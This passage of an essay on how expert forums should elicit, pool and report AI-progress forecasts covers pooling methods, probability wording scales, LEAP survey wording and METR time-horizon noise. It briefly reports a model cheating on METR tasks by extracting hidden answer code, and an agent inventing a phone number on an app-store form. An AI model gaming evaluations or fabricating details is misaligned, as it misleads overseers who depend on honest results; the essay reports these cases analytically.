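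If people won't give a number, or don't think one would mean much, the chair can ask them what observation would contradict the sentence. The five signatories wrote that none of them "would be that surprised" if AI could not reliably book a flight by the end of 2029. That statement would not be contradicted if AI booked flights perfectly by 2027 or still failed in 2029. "The best AI system will fail at least one booking in a hundred at the end of 2029" is a better sentence to sign, because a lower failure rate would prove it false.

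Narayanan seems willing to accept this kind of test. According to a commenter on *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, he has said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. This account is second-hand, and someone would still have to define "fairly general-purpose".

In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) described his framework as correct and useful unless or until there is a "discontinuity". A forum should ask him what would count as one. *AI 2027* predicts rapid but continuous progress, and if that is right, the world could change enormously without anything he would call a discontinuity.

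People also need to agree on how to judge the observation. Early in 2026, Carlini had AI agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw something well below what a competent engineer would produce. The paper attributes part of the confusion to uncertainty about what the experiment was meant to measure.

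Their own project, CRUX, gives AI agents a few long, realistic tasks and publishes detailed records of what they do. In its first test, an agent built an iPhone app and got it approved by Apple, with one avoidable human intervention. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's form, and the app's sound switch did nothing. Enthusiasts and sceptics could easily argue over that result too.

Kapoor and colleagues plan a later test of AI research automation, and before it runs, a forum could ask both camps to write down which results would count against their views. None of the *AI 2027* signatories is listed as an author of the first CRUX paper, so organisers would need to make sure that camp takes part.

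### Omissions

People can also reach agreement by leaving out whatever divides them. Comparing a joint text with its signatories' public arguments can reveal what they left out. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay. The common-ground statement records disagreement about some of them, such as whether people can control very advanced AI without solving alignment. It does not address whether governments should give "speculative" risks lower priority or whether they should slow AI development.

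Participants in the CSET workshop similarly supported transparency in general but disagreed about whether the law should require it and whether companies should tell the public or only the government. Some participants with government experience thought that companies already shared information quite willingly and that strict rules might make company lawyers more cautious. Reporting only that experts support transparency would leave out the choice a legislator has to make. The five signatories went further and agreed that companies should have to disclose their safety measures.

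To check for omissions, the chair can ask each member, before drafting begins, to list privately the questions that matter most to the decision and on which they expect the sharpest disagreement. The chair then compares the combined list with the finished text and publishes any important questions the text does not answer.

### Pressure for a single text

When a group has to publish one text, an objector must either delay publication or give in, and the easiest solution is usually to weaken the disputed sentence. The UN panel's "minimum we all agree on" is one possible result.

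The common-ground statement may contain a small example of compromise wording. Its heading says that most existing benchmarks will "likely" saturate soon, but the signatories' more specific claim is only that it is "possible" that AI will saturate every benchmark on a certain list by 2027 or 2028. The weaker word may be justified, since "all" is a stronger claim than "most", but a chair should ask whether anyone had wanted to say more.

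One test is to have members write their own versions of an important sentence before they see a draft, then vote anonymously on whether they would sign the strongest version. If 15 of 20 would sign that version and all 20 would sign a vaguer one, readers should see both sentences and both counts. If the vaguer sentence is the most that anyone believes, the members' own versions will be vague too.

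Organisers should also get separate approval from people who attended a meeting but did not write its report. Toner and colleagues thank Kapoor and Carlini as participants who contributed greatly but could not join the writing. The report may describe the consensus fairly, but readers can't tell whether Kapoor would have endorsed every sentence.

A compromise forecast works poorly when forecasters' whole worldviews conflict. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why it is hard to find a "middle ground" with *AI 2027*. A forecast halfway between the two might describe a future that neither side expects.

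### Structured disagreement or a common baseline?

RAND's researchers argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that "structured disagreement matters more than consensus". They say policymakers need to know whether experts differ over facts, models or values, because each calls for a different response. More data may help with a dispute about facts, for example, but ministers have to decide for themselves how much risk the public should bear. The researchers also expect disagreement about AGI to last until it arrives or clearly fails to, so a government that waits for consensus could wait too long.

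But governments also need a common baseline. If a defence ministry plans for AGI in 2028 and an education ministry plans for 2050, they may fund incompatible plans. The same RAND report describes how the semiconductor industry used Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as a shared baseline. That baseline helped companies, investors and governments coordinate research and investment for years.

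That precedent only weakly supports an agreed date for AGI. Chipmakers could check their progress regularly, and they kept to the curve partly because each feared falling behind the others. AGI has no such yearly measure that both camps accept. A shared early date might also push companies and countries to race towards it. RAND's researchers warn that forecasters and AI companies move in the same social circles and could make the same mistakes.

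A baseline can leave out dates, though, and consist of shared definitions, present facts, indicators, conditional forecasts and actions, with the important disagreements listed beside them. The hardest part is deciding which actions to include. RAND's researchers think government expertise and the ability to test AI systems are worth funding under any forecast. Other policies depend on the timeline, such as strict near-term safety rules, which make sense mainly if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which makes sense mainly if it is not.

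A forum can test agreement on a proposed action by asking each member whether they would still support it if the other side's forecast dates turned out to be right, given the money and attention it would take away from other problems. Almost any action can look sensible under every forecast if nobody counts what it takes away.

Some decisions still require a single planning date. A government building power stations, for instance, has to assume some level of demand from data centres. Ministers can choose that assumption after hearing the disagreement, and should label it as their own. If they present it as what the experts agreed, officials will have less reason to revisit it when the evidence changes.

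## How should a forum state the uncertainty that remains?

A minister choosing a planning date needs to know how far the experts still disagree and how sure each of them is. In the earlier example, Ana gave a 60% chance that AI would do nearly all AI research by 2030, and Ben gave 2%. Suppose a forum has ten members who agree with Ana and ten who agree with Ben, and more discussion isn't changing anyone's mind. The chair can publish one pooled forecast, a full distribution, or a separate number for each camp.

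### One number or two?

The simplest pool is the arithmetic mean, which is 31%. Another common one is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

$$\text{pooled odds} = \sqrt{\frac{0.60}{0.40}\times\frac{0.02}{0.98}} \approx 0.175, \qquad p = \frac{0.175}{1+0.175} \approx 15\%$$

Nobody in the forum believes 31% or 15%. The median is also 31%, halfway between the two middle answers, but it would jump to 60% or 2% if one member changed camps.

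The choice of pooling method can decide a policy. Suppose a programme costs £100 million and would prevent £400 million of damage if the event happened. It is worth the money if the probability is above 25%, so the minister would fund it at 31% and reject it at 15%. If she sees each camp's number separately, she can work out how much weight Ana's camp needs for the programme to be worthwhile. With a weight of *w* on Ana's camp, the probability is 0.60*w* + 0.02(1 − *w*), which is above 25% when *w* is above about 40%. She can then ask her advisers whether Ana's camp has at least a 40% chance of being right.

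The arithmetic mean is the correct figure for someone who thinks one camp is right and has no idea which. But the weights should change as evidence comes in. Suppose researchers find something that is three times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. Ana's camp should then move from 60% to 82%, and Ben's from 2% to 6%, for an equally weighted mean of 44%. But Ana's camp also gave that finding a higher probability in advance, so the minister should raise that camp's weight from 50% to about 68%, which brings the minister's forecast to 57%. If a forum keeps averaging its camps equally, it will respond too slowly to evidence that favours one of them.

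The geometric mean of odds has a better record on short-range questions. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula that takes this mean, by averaging the logarithms of the odds, and then moves the result further from 50%. The formula beat several widely used alternatives on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. Moving the result makes sense when each forecaster knows something the others don't, because their combined evidence is then stronger than anyone's alone, but it makes less sense after members have spent weeks sharing their evidence. In the example, it would move the geometric mean of 15% closer to Ben's 2%, although half the forum says 60%.

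The geometric mean is also very sensitive to tiny probabilities. The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk ended with medians of 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics. The arithmetic mean of these is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. People are not good at stating very small probabilities. In one Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events. A pooled forecast that depends so much on tiny probabilities may mostly reflect how the organisers asked for them.

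When camps are this far apart, the forum should print both numbers first. If a minister also needs a single figure, the chair can add one and state the rule and weights used to calculate it. Pooling loses much less information when forecasts cluster around one value.

The chair also has to decide who belongs to which camp, and profession is a poor guide. Murphy and colleagues compared LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on questions about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not far above what chance would produce. Yet one expert wrote of a "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI" while another called the rapid scenario "unhinged". Reporting one number per profession would have made the panel look united. A forum could group members by their answer to a crux, or plot every forecast as a dot so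 readers can see whether there are camps.

### Full distributions

For dates and quantities, each member can give a range. The organisers can combine these ranges by averaging the probabilities that members give to each outcome, or by averaging each percentile across members, such as the 10th and the 90th.

Suppose one camp gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives between 2028 and 2032, and the other gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 2052 and 2072. Each puts 10% before its range and 10% after. Averaging the 10th and 90th percentiles produces a range of 2040 to 2052. Each camp gives that period a chance of at most 10%, so the forum would be telling a minister to expect AGI when neither camp does. Averaging the probabilities instead produces a distribution with two peaks, one for each camp, which shows her the disagreement she needs to see.

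When the members don't form camps, averaging percentiles may work better. Murphy and colleagues cite Ranjan and Gneiting's result that averaging well-calibrated forecasters' probabilities gives a miscalibrated forecast. The averaged forecast tends to be too wide because it adds the forecasters' disagreement to the uncertainty each had already allowed for. Karger and colleagues therefore take the median of each percentile for their main results, citing evidence that this may be more accurate. They average the distributions when they want to show disagreement.

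The range of LEAP's forecasts for the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 depends on how the experts' answers are combined. The median of the experts' 25th percentiles was 9%, and the median of their 75th percentiles was 28%. The average of their distributions put the middle half of outcomes between 7.3% and 34.6%. Both are fair summaries, but a reader who sees only the first will underestimate how much the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues also describe what "the median expert" thinks, but the 9% and the 28% can come from different people.

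Even a full distribution can hide uncertainty if it combines very different futures. Karger and colleagues found that the 10th-to-90th percentile range of economists' averaged forecasts for growth in 2025–2029 was 0.7% to 4.6% a year overall, and 1.2% to 6.4% under rapid AI progress. Because most economists thought rapid progress unlikely, that scenario has little effect on the overall forecast. A finance ministry that wants to prepare for rapid progress should ask for the forecast that assumes it.

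Organisers should also say how they treated extreme answers. Karger and colleagues capped growth forecasts at 10% a year to keep a few outliers from dominating the measured spread. The AI experts' 90th percentile reaches the cap, and some of these experts forecast growth well above it. A minister worried about 20% annual growth can't tell from the averaged distribution how many experts share her worry.

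### Likelihood and confidence

Many official bodies report uncertainty in words with fixed meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a scale for likelihood, and so does Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the standard for analysis in American intelligence agencies.

| Expression | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Not on the scale |
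| Almost certain | Not on the scale | 95–99% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | Not on the scale |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% | Not on the scale |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | Not on the scale |
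| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Not on the scale |
| Almost no chance | Not on the scale | 1–5% |

The same word can mean different things on the two scales. An American intelligence analyst would call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's categories also overlap, so "likely" covers anything from 66% to 100%. A forum on AI would have to choose one scale and say which, especially if its readers come from both defence and environment ministries.

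The IPCC's second scale is for confidence, with five levels from very low to very high. Its writers choose a level by considering how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Two forecasts can have the same likelihood but different levels of confidence. Everyone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A forum might also give AGI a 50% chance by 2035, but with low confidence, because the evidence is thin and next year's data could change the estimate a lot. A minister should be more willing to revisit a plan based on the AGI estimate.

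Under ICD 203, analysts should also explain why they are uncertain, which assumptions their judgement depends on and, where appropriate, what developments would change that judgement. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Otherwise a hurried reader could take "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" as a warning that an attack is coming.

Fixed meanings for probability words help only if readers know them. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) gave IPCC sentences to people in 24 countries and asked what probabilities the words conveyed (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). Readers' answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their answers closer to the official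 meaning.

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested where to put the numbers that define probability terms, using the ICD 203 scale and 924 online participants. Some readers saw the range in brackets after each term, others could click to open a table or hover over the term to see its meaning, and a control group got no numbers. Only the brackets helped substantially. Readers' interpretations matched the standard 66% of the time with brackets and 32% with no numbers. A forum that defines its terms in an annex should therefore expect most readers to miss the definitions. Even with brackets, about a third of interpretations did not match the standard, and the experiment did not test whether readers made better decisions.

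Some experts object that an exact figure suggests more knowledge than they have. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this by rounding nearly 900,000 geopolitical forecasts to the categories that verbal scales use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, so the finer distinctions contained information. But these were again short-range questions. For AGI in 2040, the difference between 31% and 34% probably means nothing, but the difference between 2% and 30% matters, and the IPCC's "unlikely" covers both.

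### Two official statements on AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that between now and 2030, AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. This rules out almost nothing, since it would be correct whether AI stayed about as capable as it is today or transformed scientific research.

A policymaker can still use the range to test a plan against all three futures and to reject advice that treats any one of them as certain. The experts also name possible causes for her staff to watch, such as shortages of data or energy that could slow progress and AI that could accelerate it by speeding up AI research. But she can't tell from the range whether to spend ten times as much preparing for an acceleration as for a plateau, or the reverse.

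People can assign probabilities to futures like these. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave average probabilities of 38.6% for slow progress by 2030, 47.4% for moderate progress and 14.0% for rapid progress. A forum can't simply apply these numbers to the Safety Report's three futures, because even the "slow" scenario has AI doing half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. The numbers also depend on who answers and when. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey gave the rapid scenario 10%, while the median economist in LEAP's February 2026 survey gave it 20%.

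A forum with the two camps from the earlier example could write something like this:

> In November 2026, ten members gave a probability of about 60% that AI will do nearly all AI research by the end of 2030, and ten gave about 2%. They disagree mainly about whether AI will learn to choose research directions. Companies publish little evidence on this, so the forum has low confidence in both figures. Most of the members who gave the lower figure would raise their forecasts if a model ran a research programme for three months without help.

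This statement commits each camp to a forecast that someone can score, explains why the camps differ, and gives the minister something to watch for.

The UN panel's preliminary report came with stronger language and no probabilities. In the United Nations announcement of the report, Bengio says science can't currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. That would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were one in a million or one in two. His co-chair, Ressa, says the risks are "too high", which combines an estimate of the danger with a judgement about how much danger is acceptable. Ministers may well agree with her, but they can't tell what probability she has in mind.

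The panel warns that evidence about AI may become clear only when it is too late to act on it. If that is right, governments will have to decide while confidence is still low, so they will have even more need to know the likelihoods. By the panel's own argument, a panel that waits until it can state a probability with high confidence will report it too late.

Researchers can sometimes recover a forecast from vague wording. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* presents a method for inferring the probabilities that imprecise statements convey and scoring them like ordinary forecasts, and applies it to fourteen documents on complex political subjects. Researchers could do the same with official statements on AI, but the scores would depend partly on the reader's inference, and an official could always reply that she meant something else.

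### LEAP's 23%

Numbers can also mislead if the organisers change their meaning when they write them up. LEAP's survey asked experts what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for the general level of AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer by itself. The experts' average answers were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, but the organisers reported the 23% as a probability instead of a predicted share of the vote.

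In a footnote to their paper of 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues described the question in yet another way, as asking for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. The paper therefore mixed up three quantities: the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that the panel will call it rapid, and the share of panelists who will.

A forecaster's answer to the question that LEAP asked depends on more than her view of AI. If she thinks rapid progress has a probability *q*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share *b* to choose it anyway if it doesn't, her expected share is

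$$s = qa + (1-q)b$$

Two people with very different views can therefore give the same answer:

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 5% | 40% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it is | 80% | 50% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | 20% | 5% |
| Expected share | 23% | 23% |

The best answer also depends on the scoring. LEAP penalised the squared error, which rewards people for giving the expected share, 23% in both cases. If it had penalised the absolute error, the first forecaster should have said 20% and the second 5%. Few people would work this out during a survey, particularly after reading more than three pages about the scenarios.

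Readers raised three objections to the paper online. One was that the summary had dropped the words "best matching". Those words matter because someone could choose the rapid scenario as the closest of the three scenarios without expecting everything in it. The institute quickly accepted this objection. Another was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. The institute accepted this after a longer exchange, and by 2 December it had changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

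The remaining objection was that even the slow scenario was too ambitious, since it included household robots that could load a dishwasher. The institute defended the scenarios, and one of the paper's co-authors pointed out that other people thought the slow scenario had already happened, and that anyone who expected less progress could still choose it as the best match.

The institute asked about the panel's votes so that it could score the forecasts and reward accuracy. People may still argue in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count votes. Ezra Karger also argued that the mistake had no large effect on the paper's five main findings, and answers to other questions support those findings. But changing the wording now can't establish what people meant when they answered. One superforecaster said he had answered as if the question were about the chance of rapid progress,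 and others probably did the same. One critic suggested asking in future for both a direct probability of rapid progress, which nobody may ever be able to score, and a forecast of the panel's vote, which the institute can score.

A summary must preserve the question that people answered, including the event, the date, any condition, and whether the number is a probability, a share of people or a quantity. The LEAP paper contains another 23%, the share of experts whose median forecast had AI solving at least 90% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2030. The other 23% is a predicted vote share, but a careless editor could describe both as "a 23% chance".

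A summary can misstate the question that forecasters answered. Karger and colleagues say they asked participants which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match to the real world, but in one caption they describe the answers as the probability that a scenario most closely describes the real world. The two are the same only if participants trusted the panel to judge correctly. A chair can catch such errors before publication by asking someone who has never seen the survey to read the summary sentence and write down the question it answers. If that question differs from the one in the survey, the sentence needs rewriting.

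## How long does it take to tell two trend forecasts apart?

Once a forum has published scorable forecasts, its members have to wait for the outcomes. With trend forecasts, it can take years to see which trend is right, and the measure may stop working before then. The wait can be this long even though new models and scores come out every month, because rival trends start close together and the measurements are noisy.

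### Two trends and one measurement

Suppose Carla and Dan both start from METR's May figure for Claude Mythos Preview, a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, meaning the model completes tasks of that length half the time. Carla expects the horizon to keep doubling every four months. Dan expects it to double every seven months, which was METR's original estimate. *METR Time Horizons* also predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing power.

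After *t* months, Carla's forecast is larger than Dan's by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{t/4}}{2^{t/7}} = 2^{3t/28} \approx 2^{0.107t}$$

| Months from the start | Carla's forecast | Dan's forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45 hours | 29 hours | 1.6 |
| 12 | 128 hours | 53 hours | 2.4 |
| 18 | 362 hours | 95 hours | 3.8 |
| 25 | 1,218 hours | 190 hours | 6.4 |

METR's 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of about 6.5. If each forecast has an interval that wide around it, the two intervals will overlap for about 25 months. Requiring no overlap is a strict test, because a result exactly on Carla's forecast would count heavily against Dan's after roughly half that time. A result between the two forecasts would still fit both at that point.

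After 25 months on Carla's trend, AI would complete half of the tasks that take a person seven months. The longest task in the set METR was using in May takes less than 30 hours. Carla's forecast passes 30 hours in under four months and Dan's in just over six. By then, the two forecasts still differ by at most a factor of 1.6.

METR has since added longer tasks, and it published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI began releasing Astra about six months after METR tested Mythos Preview, so Carla would have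 expected 45 hours and Dan 29. A 40-hour work week is closer to Carla's number, but an interval as wide as the one for Mythos Preview would easily cover both, and the two models' figures come from different sets of tasks.

Some disagreements can't be resolved on this timescale. It would take about eight years to distinguish a doubling time of 3.6 months from one of 4 months with the same test. If Dan expects the slowdown to begin only in late 2027, he and Carla will make identical forecasts until then, and the 25 months will start at that point.

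A badly wrong forecast can fail much sooner. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. By early March, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. But she noted that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which makes it very hard to tell different levels of capability apart.

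Using data up to April 2026, another group predicted that the time horizon of models answering without writing out their reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, which passed the 2028 forecast within months. The group could give only a rough estimate because Astra did so well on their tasks.

### More models, and the errors they share

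Measuring several models helps because their errors partly cancel. If nine equally strong models came out at about the same time and their errors were independent, the interval for their average would be a third as wide in doublings. Carla and Dan would then need about 8 months instead of 25.

But all the models share METR's tasks and human times. The variance of the average of *n* models is

$$\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{n}$$

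and only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. If half of the variance for a single model is shared, nine models shorten the wait only to about 19 months. A thousand models would still leave it at nearly 18.

The shared part is probably large. In a March note, METR (2026) names the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. Another shared source is the time people need for each task. When METR expanded its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated times for the other 26 (METR, 2026). The March note suggests that about 80% of these kinds of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and that the longest tasks are probably overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the strongest models' horizons by around 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from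 no change to a 60% cut.

An error that lengthens every time horizon by the same factor, even by a factor of two, doesn't change the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

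Carla and Dan should worry more about errors that change with task length, because these can be mistaken for faster or slower progress. For example, METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. Such a difference could change the estimated doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for it without more data from METR.

The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown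 exponentially. But if difficulty also levels off among tasks that take weeks, the horizon could rise sharply and make Carla's forecast look right without much change in ability.

### Thirty-six questions

A forum could ask many separate yes-or-no questions instead of following one trend, and see whose probabilities fit the answers better. Suppose Carla gives each event a 70% chance, Dan gives each 50%, and 70% of the events happen. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the actual results under Carla's forecasts divided by their probability under Dan's. Each event that happens multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each event that doesn't multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

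If the forum wants a ratio of 20 to 1, enough to take someone who began undecided between Carla and Dan to about 95% confidence in Carla, the number of independent questions it needs on average is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{0.7\ln 1.4 + 0.3\ln 0.6} \approx \frac{3.00}{0.082} \approx 36$$

Luck still matters a lot at that point. After 36 questions, the ratio is at least 20 in slightly under half of cases, and Dan is ahead in about 9%. If Dan had said 60% instead of 50%, the forum would need about 139 questions. If Carla said 90%, Dan said 10%, and 90% of the events happened, it would need about two. A forum short of time should therefore look for questions on which its members' forecasts are far apart.

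If the error in the November result is about as large as the error for Mythos Preview, a horizon of 40 hours favours Carla's trend over Dan's by only about 1.2 to 1.

A forum could probably find thirty-six questions in about seven months, as LEAP does, but questions about one technology are rarely independent. For example, whether AI passes certain mathematics, coding and cybersecurity tests by December may depend on whether one company releases its next model in time. If the company delays it, all three answers could be "no" for that reason, and the forum would not have learned about three separate capabilities.

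A rule of thumb from survey statistics shows how much this costs. If *n* questions have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, they contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 36 questions are worth about 4.5. Adding more barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which here is 5.

METR has a similar problem with its tasks, some of which are closely related. It gives each task in a family of *k* a weight of 1/√*k*, so a family of 16 counts as four tasks. A forum could group its questions by what they depend on and weight them in the same way. It could also ask about things that don't all depend on the next model release, such as electricity supply, chip exports, court rulings and how many hospitals use AI, although many of those questions would not be about capability.

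### When the measure fails first

All these waiting times assume that the measure keeps working. In 2026 it often did not.

In March, METR corrected an error in how it fitted its curves. An extra term had made every curve slightly too shallow, which tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so progress looked faster than it was. The largest cuts to the horizons were 20%, about as big as the gap that opens between Carla's and Dan's forecasts in three months.

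Even the corrected method gives odd results when a model's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it had not really done, its measured horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the same model's horizon by 40%, to just over 7 hours.

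METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three values for its 50% horizon:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
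| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and Carla's and Dan's trends would take about three and a half years to differ by that much. Their forecasts for the time of the test were about 27 and 22 hours, so the choice of rule on cheating would have affected the result far more than the pace of AI progress.

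The research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. In June 2026 it published a corrected set of 43, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. By September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch had declared the tier saturated. A forecast of the score on the original 50 problems can't be compared directly with scores on the corrected set. Two people who disagree about progress in 2027 can't use the tier to test their forecasts, because scores can't rise any further.

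*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, slightly less than the 25 months Carla and Dan need.

The noise also grows as models come to solve most of the tasks in a set. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6, released three months later. By the test used for Mythos Preview, telling the two forecasts apart would take 18 months with noise like Opus 4.5's and 33 months with noise like Opus 4.6's. Adding long tasks can narrow the intervals, but only temporarily. METR more than doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or more in January, and its February progress report, METR (2026), already called the expanded set "nearly saturated".

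Sometimes the data needed to compare two forecasts do not arrive. For example, METR added no model to its time-horizon tracker between 8 May and at least 6 October. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it publishes a value once it has an estimate it is confident in, and that readers should not treat the tracker as a complete record. This policy is sensible, but the missing models may well be the hardest to measure, which are often the strongest.

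### What to fix in advance

Carla and Dan can avoid many of these arguments if they agree on the rules before either knows which rules would help them.

Forecasters need to name the data as well as the measure. From public models alone, one can argue that AI progress has kept the same pace, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report on Anthropic included those models and estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

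Data from ordinary work lead to yet another estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, not a work week. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of only about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable ones, and nine minutes for Google's. If Carla and Dan could each choose the data afterwards, both could claim to have been right.

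A forum should also save a copy of the task list, the results and the code on the day it records the forecasts. If someone later finds a mistake in the calculation, the organisers should recalculate the starting value along with the new ones. Otherwise a correction like METR's in March would look like a slowdown.

METR's standard rule for cheating is a reasonable default, but the organisers should also calculate the result without the suspect attempts. If the two results put different forecasters ahead, as they might have with GPT-5.6 Sol, the forum should report that it can't tell who is ahead.

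The hardest rule to write is the one for switching to a new measure. METR's new set of tasks includes more open-ended work, where current models do worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI tests for METR's researchers, who judged none of the tests useful. If a forum switched to tasks like these halfway through, Dan would seem to be winning even if AI were improving as fast as ever.

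The organisers should therefore choose the successor while the old measure still works and test several models on both, so they can convert between the two scales. They should start early because a new measure has no history. When Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of progress, one of its benchmarks had only about a year of data from before the possible change, which left little chance of detecting it.

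## What can a forum check while long-range forecasts are open?

While a forecast for 2040 is open, a forum can score its members on questions that resolve sooner. It can also watch for early signs of fast or slow progress, reward members for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, and look for mistakes it can find before the outcome is known, such as probabilities that contradict each other. Short-range questions give the strongest evidence of skill, but nobody has yet shown that the people who do best on them also make the best forecasts of AGI.

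### Short-range questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
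| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
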